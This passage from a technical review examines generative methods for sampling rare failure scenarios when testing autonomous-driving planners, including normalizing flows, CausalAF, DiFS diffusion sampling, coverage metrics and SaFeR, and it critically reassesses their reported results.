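With the same flow, the adaptive sampler needed 3,000 training runs, compared with 100,000 for uniform sampling. These figures are rough because Ding and colleagues judged by eye when the distribution of samples had become stable. The 100 million simulations given for grid search seem to have been calculated rather than run, since at one a second they would take more than three years. The collision rate given for grid search presumably counts only the collisions that a tester would keep. It can't be the share of collisions among all points on the grid,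 because that should be close to the 9% of uniform sampling.

Uniform sampling could also reach 100% if the tester discarded every harmless run. At a 9% collision rate, collecting 1,000 collisions this way takes about 11,000 runs and no training. The flow saves a lot of work if the tester wants many thousands of collisions, but the experiment doesn't test rare failures. If failures occurred once in a million runs, the sampler would have to find them in an almost entirely flat landscape, and the experiment doesn't show how many runs that would take.

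A collision rate of 100% is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the generator produces scenarios at several levels of risk. If every minimum distance $d$ from 0 to 20 metres were equally common under uniform sampling, and anything under 2 metres counted as a collision, 10% of uniformly sampled scenarios would be collisions, close to the reported rate. A generator whose density exactly follows $e^{-d}$ would produce 86% collisions and 14% near misses. The reported generator may have concentrated on collisions because of its sampler or how its users drew the noise.

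### The perfect score that missed most of the failures

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a sampling method that gives each sample a random push and lets it roll over the landscape like a ball. With this sampler, the flow reached a 100% collision rate after 1,000 runs, a third as many as the adaptive sampler needed. It did at least as well as every other method on both measures in the table, but Ding and colleagues report that its samples were all concentrated in one mode.

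The collision rate therefore doesn't measure coverage. Reinforcement learning with one bell curve also came close to the flow's rate, reaching 97% after 1,000 runs, although it can represent only one mode. Adding more bell curves hardly helped, because one of them ended up with almost all the weight. The case for the adaptive flow rests almost entirely on its ability to find other collisions, which the table doesn't show.

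To show that the generator covers many modes of failure, the paper relies on plots of the generated positions and velocities. The plots show several groups of scenarios, and the groups change with the route. But the paper gives no count of the modes, no estimate of how many a method missed, and no repetition with different random starts. The experiment produced enough data to measure coverage. The version with a uniform sampler used about 100,000 runs, which at a 9% collision rate should include about 9,000 collisions, with some from every mode of reasonable size. The paper could have reported what share of these collisions lay close to a scenario from the adaptive generator.

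### Six agents on easy and hard crossings

Ding and colleagues then used the generator to compare six driving agents, all trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent had to reach a goal without leaving the road or hitting the cyclist. It received rewards for progress and penalties for either error.

Of the six agents, DQN, DDPG and SAC are off-policy methods, which store past experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it. A2C and PPO are on-policy methods, which learn only from recent runs. The sixth agent is model-based, so it learns to predict what will happen and uses those predictions to plan its actions. DQN and A2C controlled only acceleration along a fixed route, while the others also steered, so according to the paper, these two groups should not be compared directly.

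After training on uniformly sampled cyclists, the six agents had nearly the same rewards and collision rates on uniform scenarios. They differed clearly on generated scenarios, where the model-based agent did best.

A harder test can separate agents more easily because it can make the difference between their collision counts larger relative to chance variation. Suppose that one agent collides in 1% of uniform scenarios and 20% of generated ones, and another collides in 2% and 40%. In 1,000 uniform runs, the expected difference is 10 collisions, and chance typically shifts it by about 5. In 1,000 generated runs, the expected difference is 200, and the typical shift is about 20. The second test therefore needs far fewer runs to show which agent is worse at these crossings.

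This agent isn't necessarily worse in traffic. The generator changes how often each scenario occurs, so a collision rate on generated scenarios doesn't measure how often an agent would collide on the road. The generator also seems to have learned its scenarios against the simple controller, before the six agents replaced it. A cyclist who is dangerous for one vehicle is often dangerous for another, but the generated scenarios may miss mistakes that are specific to one agent.

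The test could have missed further modes because it drew its scenarios from noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.2$ instead of the standard 1. According to Ding and colleagues, less noise gives scenarios with higher density, which should also be riskier. But less noise doesn't give higher density in flows in general, because density also depends on how much the flow stretches the noise. In the example with a safe strip between -3 and 3, noise near zero lands in the strip, so reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2 raises the share of safe draws from 0.8% to 4%.

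Less noise can even remove whole modes. If a flow over a single number has four equally common modes in a row, each takes a quarter of the standard bell curve, and the outer two lie below about -0.67 and above about 0.67. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the outer two together receive less than 0.1% of the draws instead of 50%. (If 0.2 is the variance, they receive about 13%.) With four numbers, a flow can arrange its modes around the centre instead of in a row, so the real loss may have been much smaller. But less noise still concentrates the draws and reduces coverage, so a generator that has learned every mode may not produce them all in the test.

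### When training on dangerous scenarios helps

The six agents were also trained on the harder, generated scenarios, then tested on both uniform and generated cyclists. On uniform cyclists, they did about as well as agents trained only on uniform cyclists.

On generated cyclists, the results depended on the agent:

- The model-based agent had already handled the dangerous crossings well after ordinary training, and the new training did not make it better. Ding and colleagues suggest that it had learned to predict the cyclist's path in easy scenarios and could use the same predictions in hard ones.
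- DQN, DDPG and SAC improved slightly. Their collision rates rose early in training and then fell quickly, but they still failed in some scenarios they had not met.
- A2C and PPO did not improve. Their collision rates gradually rose during training and never came down.

The proposed explanation for the last two results is the replay buffer. The generator produces several kinds of danger, and an agent that learns only from recent runs may learn less well when the kind changes. An agent with a buffer keeps averaging over all of them. The results give this some support, because the agents with buffers improved and those without didn't, whether or not they could steer. Among the agents that controlled only acceleration, DQN improved and A2C didn't. Among those that also steered, DDPG and SAC improved and PPO didn't. But nobody removed the buffer from one agent or added it to another, so other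 differences between the algorithms could be responsible.

Ding and colleagues caution that these conclusions might hold only in this environment, and results from their next flow model soon supported that caution.

### CausalAF and the return to the collision rate

*CausalAF* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator intended to build whole traffic scenes instead of placing one cyclist. In a typical scene, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle and is hit because the vehicle blocks the car's view. A generator that learns only positions can find this cause only by chance.

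In CausalAF, a person first draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the pedestrian scenario, one arrow runs from the parked vehicle to the car, and two more run from the car and the pedestrian to the collision. The flow then builds the scene one object at a time and must create causes before their effects. It must also generate each object's behavior using only that object's causes, so an unrelated vehicle elsewhere on the road doesn't affect the result.

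The training now uses REINFORCE, the same rule as *Learning to Collide*, and no longer uses weighted likelihood, recorded traffic or the adaptive sampler. The reward is 1 when the smallest distance falls below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the collision rate, so the objective gives no extra reward for finding a second mode.

The tests ran in a two-dimensional simulator with three situations: a driver who runs a red light at an intersection, a hidden pedestrian at a crossing, and an oncoming vehicle on a highway where a parked car forces a lane change. The ego vehicle brakes when its radar detects an obstacle ahead, so a collision requires a blocked view and too little distance to stop. The baselines were the 2020 flow, *Learning to Collide*, SAC used as a scenario generator, and STRIVE, which learns normal traffic from data and then optimizes it towards accidents. The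 table gives the average collision rate of the generated scenarios, with the spread that *CausalAF* reports.

| Generator | Intersection | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Collide* | 63% ± 28 | 69% ± 41 | 85% ± 10 |
| 2020 flow with adaptive sampler | 31% ± 54 | 43% ± 56 | 56% ± 36 |
| SAC | 47% ± 61 | 38% ± 49 | 58% ± 41 |
| STRIVE | 64% ± 12 | 55% ± 10 | 67% ± 16 |
| CausalAF without either rule | 29% ± 84 | 35% ± 65 | 53% ± 69 |
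| CausalAF with the order rule only | 69% ± 52 | 57% ± 48 | 88% ± 4 |
| CausalAF | 98% ± 1 | 83% ± 13 | 91% ± 6 |

The 2020 flow reached 100% in its own test but only 31% to 56% in this one. Dangerous scenarios are harder to find here because the scenes contain more objects and the ego vehicle brakes for anything it can see. The flow's sampler also uses some of its samples to look for new modes, which doesn't count toward this score. The scores therefore don't show which generator covers more kinds of failure.

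The figures after the ± sign must contain an error or measure something other than standard deviation, because a rate between 0% and 100% that averages 29% can't have a standard deviation near 84 percentage points. CausalAF's lead over the version without the rules is large in all three situations, but these figures don't show how reliable it is. Another test supports the idea behind the rules. As the researchers added irrelevant vehicles to the pedestrian scene, the version without the rules got steadily worse, while CausalAF's performance stayed about the same.

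The paper also proves that a causal graph closer to the true one makes collisions more probable. However, the proof assumes the corresponding statement for each object separately, so it adds little to the experiments.

Ding, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a causal graph restricts what the flow can generate, and check how much this reduces variety. The variance of the positions and velocities was almost the same with and without the graph. But one broad group of scenarios can have the same variance as two narrow groups far apart, so this doesn't show that the number of modes stayed the same.

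Four of the six types of agent from 2020 were tested again in the new study. After ordinary training, they collided in 2% to 12% of normal scenarios, 48% to 87% of scenarios from the 2020 flow and 80% to 98% of those from CausalAF. Their robustness ranking was nearly the reverse of the 2020 ranking. The model-based agent, the most robust in 2020, now had the highest collision rate in all three situations on scenarios from both flows. PPO, one of the weakest in 2020, had the lowest rate on CausalAF's scenarios in every situation. One possible reason is that predicting a cyclist's steady path helps when the agent knows where the cyclist is, as the agents did in 2020, but not when a parked vehicle hides the danger.

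Training on CausalAF's scenarios reduced the agents' collision rates on those scenarios to between 7% and 16%. PPO improved as much as the others, falling from 86% to 12% at the intersection, although in the 2020 tests it had learned nothing useful from dangerous generated scenarios. The retrained agents also collided in only 1% to 6% of scenarios from the 2020 flow-based generator and 1% to 4% of those from *Learning to Collide*. This result is more interesting for coverage, because if CausalAF had found just one narrow kind of collision, training on its scenarios would probably not have protected the agents in the other generators' scenarios. However, the agents may simply have learned to drive very slowly, which the results can't rule out because they record only collisions.

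Ding, Lin and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it assumes the human-drawn causal graph is correct. They hope to learn such graphs from data in future. Until then, CausalAF can be efficient only at finding collisions whose causes somebody has already thought of. Waymo's engineers might well have drawn an arrow from a stopped school bus to the car's decision to wait, but they would have been much less likely to draw one from the bus to the rule for clearing the way, which made the car drive on.

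## How do diffusion models sample many kinds of failure?

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), by Delecki and colleagues, trains a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to produce scenarios in which the system fails. DiFS needs only a simulator, a safety margin and a base distribution, whereas CausalAF needs a person to draw the causes of a collision in advance.

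### From noise to a scenario

Training starts from known scenarios and adds random noise to each one in $K$ small steps:

$$\mathbf{x}_k = \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\;\mathbf{x}_{k-1} + \sqrt{\beta_k}\;\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_k$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_k$ is fresh noise drawn from a bell curve, and the fixed number $\beta_k$ sets how much noise step $k$ adds. After the last step, almost nothing but noise remains. The network learns to undo one step at a time. To generate a new scenario, the tester starts from pure noise and applies the network $K$ times, adding a little fresh noise at each step.

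A simple example shows how this produces separate modes. Suppose each failure is a single number, either -3 or 3 with equal probability, and the current noisy value is 0.5. Early in the process, this value is a tenth of the original number plus noise at almost full strength, and the best guess at the original is 0.45, near the midpoint. Later, when the original and the noise have equal weight, the same value gives a best guess of 2.9. So the early steps leave both modes open, and the later ones settle on one. Because each step adds fresh noise, the same starting point can end in either mode, whereas in a normalizing flow it always leads to the same scenario.

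### The training loop

A diffusion model needs examples, and failures are too rare to supply them at the start. DiFS therefore approaches failure in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the base distribution, simulate them, record their safety margins and train the model on all of them.
2. Set a threshold so that the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the batch lies below it, but never set it lower than the failure threshold.
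3. Pick target margins at random between the failure threshold and the current threshold, and generate one scenario for each target.
4. Simulate the new scenarios and add them, with their true margins, to the stored collection.
5. Retrain the model on every stored scenario below the threshold, lower the threshold to match the worst fraction of the latest batch, and return to step 3 until it reaches failure.

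Delecki and colleagues used 10,000 scenarios per round. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in four of their five test problems and to 0.3 in the hardest.

In the two-corner problem, the margin is $3 - \min(|x_0|, x_1)$, and half of all ordinary scenarios have a margin above 3 because their $x_1$ is negative. The first threshold is therefore about 3, which removes the lower half of the plane and keeps both the left and right sides. If the model then hit every target exactly, the threshold would halve each round, to 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and never reach zero. The reported runs took about four rounds, presumably because the model often overshoots its targets.

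Storing old scenarios protects against losing a failure mode when one batch happens to miss it. The cross-entropy method lacks this protection because it fits each new proposal to the latest batch alone. In DiFS, when the threshold reaches 1.5, the training data still include about 89 scenarios from the first batch, roughly 45 on each side. But at a threshold of 0.75, only about three of the first 10,000 scenarios remain, and coverage of both corners then depends on scenarios the model generated.

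DiFS can leave out the corrective weights of the cross-entropy method because its model learns which scenarios belong to each target margin. Oversampling small margins changes how many examples the model sees at a margin of 1, but half of those examples should still lie on the left and half on the right. But if the model wrongly puts 70% of them on the right, it trains on that lopsided output in the next round, and no term in the method restores the share to 50%.

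Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS with and without the target margin on the two-corner problem. DiFS converged in an average of 4 rounds with the margin and 8 without it. Coverage, a score for how much of the true variety the samples reach, was 0.84 with the margin and 0.80 without it, but the scores varied by 0.06 to 0.08 across five runs. The experiment is evidence that the target margin speeds up training, but it gives little evidence that the margin preserves modes.

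### Density and coverage

A flow that had found only one mode still had a 100% collision rate, which shows that failure rates can't measure variety. Naeem and colleagues proposed two better-suited scores in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), partly because earlier measures were sensitive to outliers and could fail to detect missing modes. Both scores compare generated samples with a set of true samples, which for failure sampling comes from random simulation.

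Take $N$ true failures and $M$ generated scenarios $\mathbf{y}_j$. Around each true failure, draw a ball $B_i$ just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest true neighbour. Then

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\mathbf{y}_j \in B_i] \qquad\quad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{some } \mathbf{y}_j \in B_i]$$

Density rises when generated scenarios fall where true failures are common. Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated scenario nearby.

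Suppose six true collisions involve cyclists riding at 2, 3, 4, 11, 12 and 13 metres a second, and $k$ is 1. Each ball then extends 1 metre a second to either side of its collision's speed. A generator produces speeds of 2.5, 3.2, 3.6 and 8. The first three each lie in two balls and the last lies in none, so density is 6/4, or 1.5. Coverage is 3/6, or 0.5, because the generator has missed the three fast cyclists. If it produces 12.1 instead of 3.6, density stays at 1.5 while coverage rises to 5/6, or 0.83.

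So density can be above 1 even when a mode is missing. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) notes that the original paper gives no guidance on densities much larger than 1, and *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) finds density unreliable for increasingly large samples. Coverage is the more relevant score for judging how many kinds of failure a method reaches.

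Even a perfect generator usually scores slightly less than 1 on coverage. Delecki and colleagues compared 1,000 true failures with 1,000 generated scenarios and set $k$ to 5. If both sets come from the same distribution, a true failure is uncovered only when its five nearest points in the combined set are all true failures, which happens for about one in $2^5 = 32$ true failures. A perfect generator should therefore score about 0.97.

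Coverage is also insensitive to rare modes. A mode that holds 1% of the true failures can change the score by at most 0.01.

### Five systems, up to 1,200 numbers

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on the two-corner problem and four simulated machines. One machine, a pendulum, receives random pushes, and the other three receive wrong measurements.

| System | Numbers per scenario | Failure | Failure rate in ordinary operation |
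|---|---|---|---|
| Two-corner problem | 2 | Scenario lies in either corner | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ (calculated) |
| Balancing pendulum | 100 | Leans more than 30 degrees | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Car at an intersection | 96 | Comes within 0.06 units of the other car | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lunar lander | 400 | Touches down outside the pad | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| F-16 autopilot | 1,200 | Fails to avoid the ground | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

For the F-16, a scenario consists of six measurement errors at each of 200 time steps. The aircraft starts at 600 feet with its nose 30 degrees down, and the autopilot has to level the wings and pull up. Collecting true failures took the most computation. For the lander, it required two billion simulated landings, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

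The comparison included adaptive stress testing and a version of the cross-entropy method that used two bell curves. Every method had the same number of simulations, at most 100,000, and ran five times.

| System | Method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.876 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0 | – | – |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 0.912 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
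| F-16 | DiFS | 0.687 | 0.886 | 0.981 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 0.424 | 0.742 | 0.341 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 0.410 | 0.156 | 0.002 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced more failures than DiFS, but its failures were near only about 31 of the 1,000 true failures, while the DiFS samples were near about 876. On the F-16, DiFS had a coverage of 0.981, which is as high as the expected score of a perfect generator.

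The averages for the other two methods on the F-16 hide large differences between runs. Adaptive stress testing had a mean failure rate of 0.410 with a standard deviation of 0.489, which is what five runs would give if two produced almost only failures and three produced none. The cross-entropy method had a mean coverage of 0.341 with a standard deviation of 0.359. DiFS's coverage varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.005. DiFS took about seven and a half hours on the F-16, compared with 40 minutes for the cross-entropy method and nearly 13 hours for adaptive stress testing.

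These methods are easy to beat on coverage, though, especially adaptive stress testing, which looks for a single failure. Delecki and colleagues argue that Markov chain methods, which move a population of scenarios gradually towards failure, scale poorly to long scenarios, but they don't include one in their comparison.

High coverage also doesn't prove that a method finds several modes, because a single broad mode can contain great variety. To look for separate modes, Delecki and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of scenarios varies most, so that scenarios described by hundreds of numbers can be plotted in two dimensions. Using PCA and a second projection method, they found multiple modes in the disturbances of only two of the four machines, the pendulum and the lander, which had two modes each. The pendulum's modes were steady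 pushes in opposite directions.

The coverage of 0.981 on the F-16 therefore measures variety within what appears to be a single mode, as does the result on the car. The direct evidence that DiFS finds separate modes comes from the two-corner problem, the pendulum and the lander. The modes in the first two are equally common by symmetry, so DiFS is less likely to lose one. A search for failures in traffic, however, has to handle modes that differ in frequency by a factor of hundreds.

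### The same intersection from four sides

The intersection study by Wang and colleagues comes closer to that situation because its model, unlike DiFS, takes both cars' starting positions and speeds as input. It can therefore generate sensor errors for whatever starting conditions the tester specifies.

In a follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) report that they first tried a single model for all four directions from which the other car could arrive. Collisions with cars from the north, which are far more frequent, soon dominated its training data, and the model overlooked failures involving cars from the other sides. They therefore trained a separate model for each direction.

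This is mode collapse in a diffusion model, so a more flexible network can't be relied on to solve the problem by itself. Training one model per road worked because the researchers already knew how to divide the problem. A tester can't train a separate model for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

With one model per direction, the results were as follows. The dashes mean that the cross-entropy method produced no failures to score.

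| Other car arrives from | Failure rate, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 21.34% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| West | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Collisions in random simulation are rarest in the southern scenario, but more than a fifth of the diffusion model's samples for that scenario end in a collision, about 147,000 times the rate in random simulation. Wang and colleagues say that these collisions are widely scattered, with no prominent mode, and that a bell curve fits them poorly.

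The paper attributes some of the missed southern collisions to odd steering by the simulated cars after a crash. But it describes such cases as very rare, so they can't account for the full fifth of true collisions that had no generated collision nearby.

The gain over random simulation is much smaller elsewhere, at a factor of about 430 for the west, 170 for the east and 6 for the north. Collecting 1,000 collisions with cars from the north would take about 208,000 draws from the model, compared with 1.3 million random runs. The model for the north also took 90 hours to train, the longest of the four. In the west, the diffusion model covered less than half of the true collisions, although its density of 0.87 suggests that the collisions it produced were typical.

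The failure rates may be low partly because the other car behaves somewhat at random, so even well-chosen sensor errors don't always cause a collision. If a sequence of errors can cause a collision only when the other car turns left, and that car turns left in a third of runs, the sequence can cause collisions in at most a third of runs. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, prove that this limit applies to any generator that chooses the inputs and leaves the rest to chance. Wang and colleagues could estimate how much the limit matters by replaying the errors behind the 1,892 true collisions from the north, with fresh random behaviour from the other car. The share of replays that end in a collision would be about the failure rate of a perfect generator.

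### Sampling failures while driving

A failure generator can also help a car avoid collisions while it drives. The planner in the 2025 follow-up paper generates possible collisions and adjusts the car's speed to avoid them. A model with 1,000 denoising steps is too slow for this, since it takes about 25 seconds to generate 1,000 samples. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer therefore trained a one-step model to imitate it, a technique called distillation.

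Each slow model generated 200,000 samples to train a fast model, which learned to reconstruct them from noise. A second network learned to tell the reconstructions from the originals, and the fast model also learned to make the two harder to tell apart. The fast model generates 1,000 samples in 0.28 seconds, about 90 times as fast as the slow model.

The fast models had lower coverage than the slow ones in all four directions, so the paper is generous in describing their quality as comparable. Coverage fell from 0.80 to 0.74 in the south, from 0.78 to 0.58 in the east and from 0.43 to 0.31 in the west. It fell most in the north, from 0.90 to 0.20, while the failure rate there rose from 0.48% to 2.32%. The fast models had higher failure rates in every direction, so a tester who looked only at failure rates would have preferred them.

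At each time step, the planner generates 200 sequences of sensor errors for the current situation and simulates what would happen with each. It keeps the 40 runs in which the two cars come closest and records the other car's position at every later step. Then it chooses the accelerations that keep the ego vehicle as far as possible from the nearest of those positions. Close to the intersection, where the models have no training data, it reuses its last batch of positions. It discards those that no longer fit the sensor readings and takes the most cautious action that any remaining position requires.

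In 130,000 simulated crossings, the planner had 11 collisions, compared with 29 in the same number of crossings for the standard car-following rule it replaced. This reduction of about 62% is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.002$), although with so few collisions the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. The planner didn't achieve this by driving more slowly, since it failed to reach its destination in time in 85.6% of runs, compared with 86.7% for the old rule. However, such frequent late arrivals make the test an unusual model of city driving.

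It is doubtful that the variety of the samples produced the improvement. If the other car came from each side equally often, which is consistent with the old rule's collision rate, about 25 of the old rule's 29 collisions involved a car from the north. Most of the improvement must then have come from avoiding collisions with cars from that direction, where the fast model covers only a fifth of the true failures. A few typical sampled collisions may be enough for the planner to avoid crashing, or its general caution may account for most of the improvement. Running the same planner with ordinary sensor errors in place of the generated ones would distinguish between these explanations.

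### A commercial truck, and other work from 2026

All these experiments used simple driving rules. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied DiFS and adaptive stress testing to the planner of Torc Robotics' commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while errors distort the truck's measurement of the car's position.

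Random simulation found no collision in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and DiFS did so in 3% of 300. Cloud computing cost about 2 cents per collision for adaptive stress testing and 52 cents for DiFS. However, DiFS's sensor errors were far more probable, with an average log probability of about -1,490, compared with -2,870 for adaptive stress testing.

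Warner and colleagues conclude that DiFS finds more diverse failures and that adaptive stress testing suffers from mode collapse. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because nine collisions can't show much diversity and the paper gives no coverage score, which would be hard to compute from so few true failures. The researchers used K-means to sort 300 failures from adaptive stress testing into three groups. K-means always returns as many groups as the analyst specifies, so the number three means little by itself.

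DiFS also trained on only 1,000 simulations here, whereas Delecki and colleagues had used 50,000 to 100,000. The truck simulator took about 47 seconds per run, so 100,000 runs would take 54 days. DiFS's low failure rate may therefore be due more to how slow a realistic simulator is than to any weakness of diffusion models.

DiffTilt, the method of Khandait and colleagues, needs fewer expensive simulations. It trains a diffusion model once, on ordinary inputs and the system's responses to them, and then leaves the model unchanged. A second, smaller network learns from the simulations so far to predict a score $S$ that rises as a run gets closer to failure. During generation, each denoising step shifts the sample towards a higher score, so that samples approximately follow

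$$p_\beta(\mathbf{z}) \propto p_\theta(\mathbf{z})\, e^{\beta S(\mathbf{z})}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is an input together with the predicted response, $p_\theta$ is the unchanged diffusion model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. The method generates many candidates but simulates only one per round.

With DiffTilt, a tester can reuse the same diffusion model for a new safety requirement, whereas DiFS needs retraining. But DiffTilt performs falsification, so it stops at the first failure it finds. Even if it continued, it would not sample from the failure distribution, because the exponential gives more weight to more severe failures. With $\beta = 2$, a failure that scores 2 higher than an equally common one receives about 55 times its weight.

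*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (September 2026) returns to normalizing flows and passes several proposals, each meant for a different failure region, through one shared flow. Its training combines the forward divergence, to discover modes, with the reverse divergence, to fit the proposals closely around the modes it has found. A broad extra distribution, which samples everywhere else, is meant to keep the search from abandoning unexplored regions. DiFS has no such component, and after the first batch it draws every new scenario from the model it is training. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, though, a broad distribution will seldom hit a small failure region by chance, so this safeguard probably becomes less effective as scenarios get longer.

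## Could the generated failures happen, and could a driver have avoided them?

Training that rewards a scenario generator only for collisions will favour behaviour that causes them most reliably, such as a cyclist who waits at the kerb, watches the car approach and rides straight into its door. She hits the car nearly every time, and each run counts as a failure by the usual safety margin. But hardly anyone rides like that, and driving software could do little about it. Since a generator can fill every failure region with such cases, a tester needs to know whether a generated collision is plausible and whether the car could have avoided it.

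Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, multiply danger by plausibility, as the failure distribution does, but for one move at a time. Suppose that a simulation has reached state $s$ and another vehicle is about to make a move $w$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each move, given that a collision follows, is

$$P(w \mid \text{collision}, s) \;\propto\; P(\text{collision} \mid w, s)\; P(w \mid s)$$

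Some invented numbers show what the second factor does.

| Next move of the other vehicle | Probability in traffic | Chance of a collision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Steers head-on at the car | 0.0000001 | 0.9 | 0.00000009 |

A search based only on the chance of a collision picks the head-on attack, but the product makes the cut-in more than 5,000 times as likely as the attack.

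The second factor requires a model of ordinary traffic, which the 2020 flow-based generator and STRIVE learned from recordings. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SG-CADVLM*, start from real crashes. Their vision-language model, a neural network that takes both text and pictures, converts a crash report from the US road safety regulator into simulator code for the road layout and the vehicles' movements. They rate 88.1% of the resulting scenarios as critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for the baseline methods. Real crashes are plausible by definition, but if the driver in the report was looking at his phone, software may handle the same situation easily.

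### Pushing a traffic model towards danger

A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving produces ordinary driving, and a tester can push it towards danger while it removes the noise. Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, in *DiffScene* (2025), do this for one vehicle that crosses the ego vehicle's path. They score its trajectory $\tau$ by

$$J(\tau) = \lambda_s\big(-D + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}]\big) + \lambda_f\, r - \lambda_c \sum_t |v_t - v^*|$$

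Here $D$ is the smallest distance between the two vehicles, $r$ is the share of its route that the ego vehicle fails to complete, and $v^*$ is a normal speed for the other vehicle. The constants $\lambda_s$, $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_c$ and $\alpha$ set the balance. Each denoising step moves the trajectory towards ordinary driving, and several small steps along the slope of $J$ then move it towards danger. As in DiffTilt, a second network learns to predict the score, in this case from 4,000 simulated trajectories per traffic situation.

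The tests used the CARLA simulator and three planners trained by reinforcement learning. The other vehicle hit the car the planner was driving in 85% of runs at a crossing, 87% when the other vehicle ran a red light and 79% in a right-turn situation. The planners could brake or steer in response, but the other vehicle followed a trajectory that the model had generated in one pass, against a substitute planner.

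To assess realism, Xu and colleagues compared the generated paths with ordinary ones. One measure was the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other. At the crossing, it was 1.04 for their method, 1.12 for the closest rival and 1.45 for *Learning to Collide*. Taking more steps towards danger raised both the collision rate and the distance from ordinary paths, so the tester has to balance realism against collisions.

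In this study, though, "ordinary" driving means driving like a simulated agent, because reinforcement-learning agents in CARLA produced both the 6,995 training trajectories and the paths used for comparison. The scores therefore show that the dangerous vehicle drives much like those agents, which may drive quite unlike people.

### Choosing only from likely moves

Cui and colleagues use recordings of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They divide a vehicle's possible moves into 3,969 combinations of 63 acceleration levels and 63 turning rates. A network trained on the recordings assigns each combination a probability, as a language model does for the next word. Every half second, SaFeR keeps the 20 most probable moves and picks the one that brings the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle.

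The choice of 20 moves matters a great deal. The collision rate was 20.3% with 10 moves and 76.1% with 20. Going from 20 to 50 moves raised the collision rate only slightly, to 79.4%, but widened the gap between generated and recorded speeds from 0.161 to 0.495. This gap is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

Limiting how improbable each move can be doesn't make the whole manoeuvre likely. If a swerve towards the car has a probability of 5% at every step, six swerves in a row, which take three seconds, have a probability of 1 in 64 million. The limit may also exclude whole kinds of failure that do happen, such as those caused by wrong-way drivers, whereas the failure distribution would keep them at a low weight.

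SaFeR also avoids moves that would make a collision inevitable. It estimates a value for each state of the traffic:

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\; \max_{t}\; h(s_t)$$

The function $h$ is -1 while the two vehicles are far enough apart and 16 when they are too close. The maximum is the value of $h$ at the worst moment of a run, and the minimum is taken over all the ways $\pi$ that the ego vehicle could drive. If $V(s)$ is zero or less, some way of driving avoids the crash. A network learned these values from 300,000 simulated interactions. SaFeR ranks any candidate move that would leave no escape below every move that leaves one.

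### A collision with a car that isn't looking

The 76.1% is a different kind of collision rate from DiffScene's 85%. Cui and colleagues measured it with the ego vehicle on log replay, which means the car repeats its recorded path whatever happens around it, so the rate measures how often the generated vehicle can hit a car that doesn't react.

They then ran the scenarios again with a planner that reacts, and it solved 86.5% of them. Only the remaining 13.5% might reveal a fault in the planner, far fewer than the three quarters a tester might have expected.

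If the two rates cover the same scenes, at least 76.1 + 86.5 − 100 = 62.6% of SaFeR's Waymo scenes were both dangerous to a car that doesn't react and solvable by one that does. ADV-BMT, the rival with the highest collision rate, hit the replayed car in 91.5% of scenes, but the planner solved only 32.4%, so at most 32.4% can have both properties. None of the four rivals can exceed 54.9%. On scenes from nuPlan, a second collection of recordings, SaFeR's minimum is 55.8%, and two rivals could have a higher share than that.

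One planner's failure doesn't prove that a better planner would have failed too, so Cui and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable. But removing the feasibility rule from SaFeR lowered the solution rate from 86.5% to 52.7%, while the replay collision rate rose only from 76.1% to 82.7%. This is good evidence that the rule removes mostly crashes that are harder to avoid, whether or not they are unavoidable.

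Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, count collisions in yet another way. Their generator controls several vehicles at once and is built for speed. Its network learns the average velocity $u_\theta$ that carries noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ to a realistic sequence of accelerations and turns, given the scene $C$, so a single evaluation is enough:

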